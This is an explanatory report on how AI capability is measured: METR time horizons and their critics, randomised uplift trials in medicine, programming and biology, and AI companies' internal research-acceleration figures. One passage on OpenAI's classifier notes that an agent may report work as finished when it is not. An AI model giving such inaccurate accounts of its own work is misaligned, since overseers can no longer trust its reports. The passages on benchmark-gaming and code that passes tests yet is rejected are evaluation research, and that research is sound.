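METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), crediting The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length still doubles about every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, lies between January's estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. These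 figures therefore support continued rapid growth, but they do not show that growth has sped up since January.

Progress has nevertheless been faster than first forecast. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and expected models to reach a horizon of one month of human work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. A model with a horizon of one 40-hour week is about two doublings away from that. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, a model would reach 167 hours in the middle of 2027.

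### Tasks that need judgment

A program can easily check whether code passes its tests, but not whether someone has chosen a good research question. The same difficulty affects training, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts and so works best where success is easy to verify. METR's original suite could therefore overstate how well models do at work in general.

The November update tested this with tasks relevant to AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

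Press accounts of the design task conflict. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both of Newsroom America's statements could be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being good enough to use, or if they refer to different sets of designs. The grades suggest that models improved over the year. They are much weaker evidence for a doubling time, because a few grades on a quality scale have no natural unit comparable to an hour of work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

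In 2025, Kwa and colleagues looked for a similar weakness by rating their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources, novelty and surroundings that change during the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. An agent can write code that passes every test but that a maintainer would still reject.

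### Whether equal steps are equally hard

On METR's chart, the distance from 3 to 30 minutes is the same as the distance from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian find that the first step is much easier for an AI system than the second, which would make the equal spacing misleading.

One analysis estimated how difficult each of 228 tasks is for AI systems from which systems solved it, how long it takes humans, and which task family it belongs to. This approach, item response theory, is common in school testing, where a question counts as hard if only the strongest pupils answer it correctly. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model whose time horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes may therefore have improved very little.

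Allowing for the flat stretch also improved predictions. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their curves to some families of tasks and predicted results on the rest. Both versions of their curve did better than a standard logistic fit on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincide, so the criticism affects the history of the trend more than the estimates for current systems. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth on METR's chart.

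Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's general ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the pair's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of overall ability at software tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. It is still unclear whether difficulty in the November tasks keeps rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest task in the earlier suite. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect this. If difficulty levels off again, a large jump in the horizon could be mistaken for a large jump in ability.

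Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, makes the stronger claim that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. Moss argues that METR ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, so its horizon describes a task of typical difficulty. A task drawn at random may be much harder than that, so an agent averages 80% success only on far shorter tasks. But METR fits its curve to results from all the tasks, including the hard ones, and Nguyen and Fithian interpret that curve as an estimate of the average success rate at each length. On their interpretation, the horizon already reflects much of the variation in difficulty, so a tenfold error is doubtful.

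Moss also found that four shapes of growth, including steady exponential growth and growth that keeps accelerating, fit METR's data equally well. Past results are therefore little help in choosing between them, but their forecasts soon diverge. Steady exponential growth predicts that the horizon will reach 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033, while one form of accelerating growth predicts July 2028 to March 2032.

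### Errors in the human times

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis found that errors in human times affect METR's horizons much more than the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the wide differences in how fast people work would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. Taking failed human attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks then count as longer.

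If every task really takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles, but the ratio between a new model's horizon and an old one's stays the same, so the doubling time does not change. Only an error that is proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks would change the trend. ErnestScribbler identifies one such possible error that the public data cannot rule out: METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, whose speed would make long tasks look shorter than they are.

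*How to game the METR plot* raises a different objection, that most of the tasks lasting one to four hours were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises, which developers deliberately train for. A company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on more such problems, without improving the model elsewhere. METR's new tasks reduce this problem, and keeping its test problems private makes memorisation harder, but developers can still train on similar problems.

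METR generally responds to doubts about its exact figures by saying that the trend matters more. Kwa and colleagues argued in 2025 that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, agents would be able to do a large share of software tasks lasting days or weeks within a decade. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which would delay any milestone by about two years at the original pace and by one year at 3.6 months per doubling. This argument holds only if the error stays about the same size over time, but Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap between horizons on benchmarks and those on work inside OpenAI and Google is growing.

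## What a system can do for different users

METR's time horizons describe agents that work alone from complete instructions. Most people use an AI system by talking to it, so the result depends on what they ask and what they do with the answer. Claims about such use can refer to three quantities. Solo performance is how well a configuration does a task without a person. Assisted performance is how well people do the task with the system. Uplift is how much better people do with the system than without it.

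A system with excellent solo performance can still provide very little uplift. Suppose a chatbot helps people find out why their boiler has stopped working. It is right 95% of the time when it gets a full description of the fault, but only 45% of the time when the user leaves something out. If half of all users leave something out, the right answer comes up in 70% of conversations. Suppose also that users accept the right answer 80% of the time when it comes up, and work it out for themselves 20% of the time when it doesn't. Assisted performance is then

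0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 62%

If people find the fault 60% of the time without the chatbot, using it raises their success rate by two percentage points. Making the chatbot perfect on full descriptions would raise assisted users' success rate only to 63.5%, while getting every user to give a full description would raise it to 77% without improving the chatbot's knowledge of boilers.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that uplift can also be negative, although the word suggests an improvement. It adds that organisations use the word in conflicting ways. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it for the help a system gives to people with harmful aims, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next.

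### What a randomised trial can show

To measure uplift, researchers have to estimate how people would have done without the system. Comparing people who chose to use it with people who didn't is unreliable, because those who chose it may already have been better at the task. In a randomised trial, researchers assign access to the system at random. The groups are then alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so any difference in results beyond what chance would explain is due to access to the system.

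Participants can distort this comparison by not following their group's rules on AI use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that members of the control group may use a chatbot at home or see AI-written answers in an ordinary web search. The developer may also change the system during the trial by updating the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats a single trial, even one without these problems, as evidence about one configuration and one kind of user, not about AI in general.

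The average result can hide opposite effects. Suppose 70% of the people in a trial are beginners whose success rate rises by 10 points with the system, and 30% are experts whose rate falls by 20 points because they waste time on bad suggestions. The average effect is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1 point

The system helps one group and harms the other, but a reader would conclude that it makes almost no difference. A company that employs only experts would lose 20 points by adopting the system.

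Finding differences between kinds of user takes many more people than finding an average effect. If a trial has two equally large groups of users, the standard error of the difference in effect between them is twice that of the average effect, so researchers would need four times as many participants to estimate the difference as precisely. Many trials of AI systems are far too small for this. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five researchers tried to reproduce the computations in 20 scientific papers and saved time by working with an agent. The study had too few people and papers to show whether the agent helped in every field or only in some. The five researchers were also co-authors of the study and may have wanted it to succeed.

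### Medical advice for the public

In a trial with 1,298 UK adults, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people make medical decisions (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each. The options ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions that led them to choose it. The study randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own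 knowledge.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
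| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models did much worse. None of their three groups named a relevant condition more than 34.5% of the time or chose the right action more than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used the models, which implies a success rate of up to about 48%. Uplift was therefore close to zero for choosing an action and negative for naming conditions.

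Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out facts the model needed, and in nine of those 16 the participant never added any more symptoms. This helps explain why the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points below their average when they worked alone.

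An even larger loss, of at least 34 points, came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally chose to list, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two participants sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

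*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the first problem the preformulation gap, the difference between what a patient first says and the tidy case that a test gives a model. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases. *CARE-Bench* (2026) illustrates the second problem with a user who types only "I feel dizzy" and gets a reply that mixes self-care tips, emergency warnings and further questions. Each part is medically relevant, but the user can't easily tell what to do now.

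Better communication between participants and models would have fixed only part of the problem. Participants chose the right action about 43% of the time overall, and the models alone did so 56.3% of the time, so copying the model's choice every time would have raised participants' accuracy by about 13 percentage points. For naming conditions, the models alone were nearly always right, so most of the failure came from the exchange between participants and models.

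Bean and colleagues tried two ways to predict such failures without recruiting people, and neither reliably predicted how real users did. They first gave the models 236 exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and they scored poorly on different scenarios than people did.

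The trial is limited because its participants were not ill or frightened and its scenarios covered common conditions. Its data date from August to October 2024, so the success rates cannot be used to predict those for a chatbot released in late 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether their users will do better too.

More recent results are encouraging, though they address different questions. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports on a study of a Google chatbot at one hospital. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the preset safety reasons, but they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company paid for the study. It had no comparison group, so it measures assisted performance under supervision, not uplift. Xi (2026), in *Artificial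 intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises research by Cotte and colleagues in which patients who used an AI symptom checker became less uncertain and made more appropriate use of health services. This counts as uplift only to the extent that similar patients without the symptom checker would not have changed their minds as well.

### Developers who refuse to work without AI

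*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of whether AI helps experienced programmers, who might seem much better placed to benefit because they know what to ask for and can judge the answer. The 16 participants had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each submitted a list of real tasks, and the researchers decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. This design largely compares developers with themselves, so it needs fewer people than a trial that compares separate groups.

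The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. A survey of the developers would therefore have wrongly shown a substantial time saving.

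Weak models do not fully explain the slowdown. Developers lost more time on tasks they knew well, where they had less to gain from help. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also reported that the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of their projects. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings, and consider it compatible with large gains for people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Earlier studies had mostly found that less experienced workers gain more from AI.

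METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February. In the table, a negative number means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them in the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
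| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR regards the results as unreliable for another reason. More developers now refuse to do half their work without AI, so the trial is missing the people who expect the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

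For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and that AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, AI would cut the total for the remaining seven from 14 hours to 13, a saving of only 7%.

If developers hold back a task before it is randomly assigned, the comparison is still fair, but the result applies only to tasks they are willing to do without AI. Dropping a task after assignment is worse, because the two sets of tasks may no longer be similar. Some developers in the second trial did this, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to "no AI". Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

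The tasks in the first trial were already subject to some selection. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had held back from the study tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore not have applied to all of their work, even in early 2025.

METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much faster. Its *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim of "material acceleration" from recent models, but the more cautious claim fits the intervals better. The change among the ten returning developers is also hard to attribute to the models alone, because the developers had more practice with AI and submitted different tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed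 the data and estimated an average speedup of 6%, but 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that the withheld tasks would have raised the average.

METR is considering several new study designs. It could give everyone fixed tasks, which would prevent people from withholding any but would be less like their normal work. It could assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study, but even more developers would then refuse to join. Shorter trials with higher pay may keep more people in. Uplift will become harder to measure if AI becomes more useful, because measuring it requires a comparison with work done without AI, which fewer and fewer people are willing to do.

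### Beginners in a laboratory

AI models now beat most specialists on some written tests in biology. According to a METR researcher's post on lessons from a biology trial, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Safety researchers worry that such models could help untrained people do dangerous work. A written test cannot show whether they could, because a beginner also has to put the advice into practice.

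Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. After all participants had four hours of training in using language models, the researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked independently for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that model a laboratory workflow in virology. Assessors judged success without knowing who had used AI.

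Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. There was no sign of a large benefit, but nine successes were too few to rule out a moderate one. An analysis planned after the trial pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). The group with AI also tended to get further before they stopped.

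Hong and colleagues looked for kinds of people who gained more than others, such as those with more experience of biology or language models, and found none. They could test this for only one task, because too few people succeeded at the others, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

The trial measured the model's ability and the participants' skill with it together, according to a METR post by a co-author of the trial. About 40% of participants with AI never uploaded a picture, although a model could have used one to help find a fault. People with more practice, or with better tools built around the model, might have got more out of it. Developers also released four new leading models during the trial.

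Uplift can be much larger when the whole task takes place on a computer. In Scale Labs' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without them. The beginners with models also did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert results. The models often did better still by themselves, so the beginners, like Bean's participants, did not get all the help the models could offer. The ratio was near 1 in the laboratory because someone there has to carry out a correct answer by hand, whereas a beginner on a computer can just copy it.

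*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers studying uplift should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing whether uplift occurred. Such description is useful, since Bean and colleagues found out why their participants failed by reading conversations. But without a comparison group, they would not have known that people with a search engine did better. A small study may only be able to describe behaviour, but a claim about how much a system helps still needs a comparison group.

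### The user's language

A claim that a chatbot gives good medical advice to the public usually doesn't specify the language used. Everyone in Bean's trial had to speak English, so the results do not extend to people who would describe their symptoms in Urdu or Welsh, and they may not extend to every variety of English. The two opposite answers about a bleed around the brain suggest that small differences in wording can matter, and a dialect changes the wording of nearly everything a person types. But one pair of conversations is weak evidence, because a model can also give different answers to the same message.

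Translating exam questions would test only how the system performs without a user. It would not test how native speakers describe pain or whether they understand the system's reply. A better test would repeat the trial with speakers of several languages and a control group for each language.

The control groups matter because the people who do worst with a system may be the ones it helps most. Suppose English speakers choose the right action 60% of the time alone and 70% with a chatbot. Speakers of a language with few medical websites might manage 30% alone and 55% with the chatbot. Their assisted performance is 15 points lower, but their uplift is 25 points instead of 10, so the chatbot halves the gap between the groups even though it serves them unequally.

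### Which user to test with

The same score can matter to people with very different needs. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Anka Reuel, one of Salaudeen's co-authors, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 87% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. One person might take this to mean that Claude can write a research paper, and another that it can help with school homework. Testing those two claims would require different people as well as different tasks.

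One highly skilled user is enough to show that something is possible. The Riemann proof shows what a number theorist could do with Claude, even if nobody else could repeat it. It would be a mistake to expect the same success for everyone who buys the product.

Claims about a system's overall benefit should be tested on a sample that resembles the people who will use it. A health service that wants to know whether a chatbot would improve decisions across the population should test ordinary patients, including a realistic proportion who are bad at describing symptoms. An employer should test its own staff. METR's 16 developers were very unusual programmers, but they were the right sample for studying experienced maintainers of large projects.

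To test whether people can safely use a system without supervision, testers should look separately at the users most likely to come to harm, such as those who write very short messages or misread the reply. Results for typical users can't support a claim of safety, because a chatbot could improve the average decision while persuading a minority to stay at home with a serious illness. Testers need to recruit enough high-risk users on purpose, since a representative sample may contain too few to reveal the problem.

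It is more reasonable to compare people who misuse the chatbot with similar people who lack it than with everyone else. If they make more dangerous mistakes with it than similar people make without it, the developer has a problem to fix, even if the average result is good. If they make fewer, their low scores are a reason to improve the product but not to withhold it. A developer could fairly object to a test that required them to do as well as everyone else, because it could keep a useful product from everyone when only a few people misuse it.

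Claims that a system would not help anyone do serious harm are the hardest to test. A beginner's failure is weak evidence of how a trained person would do, because a trained person knows which questions to ask and can spot a wrong answer. But the most skilled person is not always the best one to test, because someone who can already do the work doesn't need the system. The system may help people in between the most, since they have some training but lack one or two skills. Beginners still matter because there are many more of them, and a small increase in their success rate could add many people capable of serious harm.

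Testers therefore need results from users at several skill levels, and so far they have much more evidence about beginners than about more skilled users. In its post, METR calls for work on expert trials to start now, though it acknowledges they will be much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, and success is hard to define when the task is to design something new rather than follow an established procedure.

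## From test results to real work

Controlled trials are slow and rarely resemble a normal working day. AI companies can also draw evidence from the work their researchers delegate to AI agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates how often those agents succeed. In October, agents working without human help finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Someone who knew only that recent models can finish tasks in METR's tests that would take a person a work week would probably have expected much higher rates.

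### How OpenAI counted successes

The averages combine very different kinds of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. The other 75% includes any task that an agent completed after a researcher stepped in, though the summary of a TechRadar article by Udinmwen (2026) presents it as a failure rate.

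There may be many such tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one intervention. If that was also true in March, when agents finished 13% of tasks of that length alone, they finished more than 26% in total.

To measure success in the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of researchers' tasks. It grouped the tasks by estimates of how long a person would have needed, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks. An AI judge may also accept an agent's report that the work is finished when it isn't. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so figures from the two reports may not be comparable.

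In September OpenAI left out every task whose outcome was uncertain, which can shift the reported success rate substantially. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, the classifier can determine the outcome of 60, and agents succeed at 46% of those. That makes about 28 known successes. Depending on how the other 40 tasks turned out, the success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%.

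OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, and this alone can change the average success rate. Suppose they delegate only monitoring and inference code, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%. If monitoring grew from 0% to 39% of the delegated tasks, the average would rise from 25% to 46%.

The average could also understate how much the agents have improved if researchers now hand over harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks than before. It could separate improvements in the agents from changes in the tasks by giving each new model the same sample of old requests.

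In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November success rates do not contradict this claim, because the definition allows for human direction and specifies no success rate. For the same reason, a research manager can't tell from the claim how often the intern's work will be usable.

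OpenAI's researchers value the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people, who said how many colleagues they would give up, in theory, to have the agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team, but interviewees also criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". The survey is good evidence that people want the agents but weak evidence that the agents increase output, since users can misjudge how AI affects their work. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

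### Google and Anthropic

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated, with people still involved.

Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its research and development work that Claude leads. It estimates that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The Rundown AI explains that Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

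Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If agents succeeded at 46% of delegated tasks but researchers delegated only a tenth of their work, the agents would complete less than 5% of that work. Readers therefore can't use the two percentages to judge which company's agents are better.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

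Naam argues that popular charts of AI progress greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. He takes a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number, and converts it to a METR-style time horizon. At an 80% success rate, these horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data imply and 41 times as long as Google's imply. Both comparisons use benchmark scores matched to the models behind the internal data.

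For the strongest models available on 1 September, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that a machine can score, which tend to be more clear-cut than what people do in their jobs. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in extrapolations of METR's trend.

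OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The table shows METR's curve fitted to the two groups of tasks, assuming typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 51 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

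The October result of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. The 80% horizon hardly grew, which fits Naam's argument, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months. So progress on real work can look slow or fast depending on the success rate used to measure it. The 80% figures are also less certain, because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours.

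Naam responds to three criticisms of the comparison. One is that the ECI may not be the best measure, and METR's results support it. If the work week reported from METR's November tests is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be around eight hours, since 80% horizons have typically been about a fifth as long. Naam's 26.7 hours would then be more than three times too long. But eight hours is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so this error would explain only a small part of the gap.

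Another criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little Anthropic data and complains that the company has published less detail than OpenAI. METR saw much more of Anthropic's data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check that judgment.

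A lead at Anthropic would only limit how far Naam's conclusion extends beyond the two companies. It wouldn't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's research than on benchmarks.

The third criticism is that researchers delegate some impossible tasks. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or finish an experiment that cannot work. Suppose an agent's success curve on feasible tasks is as steep as GPT-5's. If 10% of requests are impossible, its measured 80% horizon will be too short by a factor of 2.4, and if 19% are impossible, by a factor of 40. If more than 20% are impossible, the agent cannot reach 80% success at any task length.

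Impossible requests could therefore explain the whole gap at 80%. But they have much less effect at lower success rates. If 19% of requests were impossible, the measured 50% horizon would be only 1.8 times too short. A work week is about 18 times OpenAI's implied 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, so most of the gap at 50% must have another cause. OpenAI could measure the effect of impossible requests by asking people to attempt a sample of the tasks that agents failed.

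A difference in how the two sides measure human time could matter even more. METR's times are for newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its own tests. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the company's systems, a 12-minute task at OpenAI would take a newcomer 1 to 3.6 hours. That would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to roughly twofold to sevenfold.

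### Code that passes its tests

Part of the remaining gap may come from how benchmarks score code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic and human grading of code that early-2025 AI agents wrote for 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR scored the code with the projects' own tests, then picked one run per task at random and judged whether the project could adopt the code without substantial extra work. The graders looked for missing or incorrect functions, but also for inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting faults and other weaknesses. The agents often wrote working code that the projects could not use as it stood.

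In a larger study that followed in March 2026, four maintainers of three projects used in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 contributions written by AI, according to The Decoder. METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the contributions that had passed the benchmark's tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. If that rate applied to every model, a model that scored 60% would produce acceptable repairs for only about 30% of the problems.

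METR does not think this is a fundamental limit on what the agents can do. The agents had one attempt at each task, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR also thinks that better prompts and more elicitation could fix many of the quality problems, and it still finds benchmarks useful for comparing models. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate may be lower for current ones.

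The right standard also depends on what the code is for. A maintainer has to look after contributed code for years, whereas a researcher who needs to convert one file may be happy with a clumsy script. Some of what OpenAI's researchers delegate is probably one-off work like this, so a maintainer's standard would be too strict for it.

### Sound findings that do not combine

People who compare benchmarks with real work usually have several studies and want to combine them into one argument. Reynolds argues that this can fail even when every study is sound. One study may justify inferring the quality of drafts from benchmark scores, and another may justify inferring the quality of finished work from drafts, but together they may still not justify inferring the quality of finished work from benchmark scores.

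Reynolds illustrates this with two findings about legal software. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. Lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations when they review memos from an application that searches for its own sources. A buyer might multiply the two numbers and expect about 89% of the memos to be sound.

But suppose the application's search misses a controlling case on 20% of requests. The benchmark never tested that search, and lawyers who check only the citations in the memo do not notice that a case is missing. A fifth of the finished memos would then be defective, even though both findings are true.

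The studies measured different things and did not overlap. The firm could fill the gap by preparing its own list of the controlling cases for each request and counting omitted cases as well as invented ones. It could also require reviewers to compare each memo with that list or to run a defined search. These changes would provide the missing evidence about the firm's own memos, though they would not make the benchmark more informative about legal work in general.

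Vendors of legal research tools have made a similar mistake in their advertising. Their products retrieve passages from a legal database before the model writes its answer. In a 2025 study that Reynolds discusses, Magesh and colleagues found that vendors offered no empirical evidence when they promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" or said that relying on trusted content avoided hallucination.

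The vendors had inferred how the whole product would perform from how one component worked. Even if a database contains only real cases, the model still has to choose the right ones and describe them accurately. Magesh and colleagues registered their plan before collecting data, then tested the complete products. They found many hallucinations and incomplete answers, which show that retrieval solved neither problem.

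### Averages that hide a difference

Two studies can cover the same systems, requests and defects and still give a false prediction when someone combines them. Let *B* be a system's benchmark score, *D* the state of a draft and *Z* the state of the memo after review. The probability of a final outcome for a system with a given score is

P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ P(*Z* | *D*, *B*) × P(*D* | *B*)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. For each state, the formula multiplies the chance that a system with that score produces such a draft by the chance that review then leads to the outcome.

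A study of drafts can estimate P(*D* | *B*), and a study of reviewers usually estimates P(*Z* | *D*), the chance of an outcome for a given draft from any system. The formula uses P(*Z* | *D*, *B*), which also depends on the system's score. An analyst can use P(*Z* | *D*) instead if the score provides no further information about the result of review once the state of the draft is known. This condition, called conditional independence, fails if better systems' mistakes are more fluent and reviewers are therefore more likely to trust them.

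Suppose, for example, that a firm tests two systems on 100 requests each. The numbers are invented.

| | Higher-scoring system | Lower-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 40 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 6 | 39 |
| Defective memos predicted from the average catch rate | 1 | 4 |
| Defective memos in fact | 4 | 1 |

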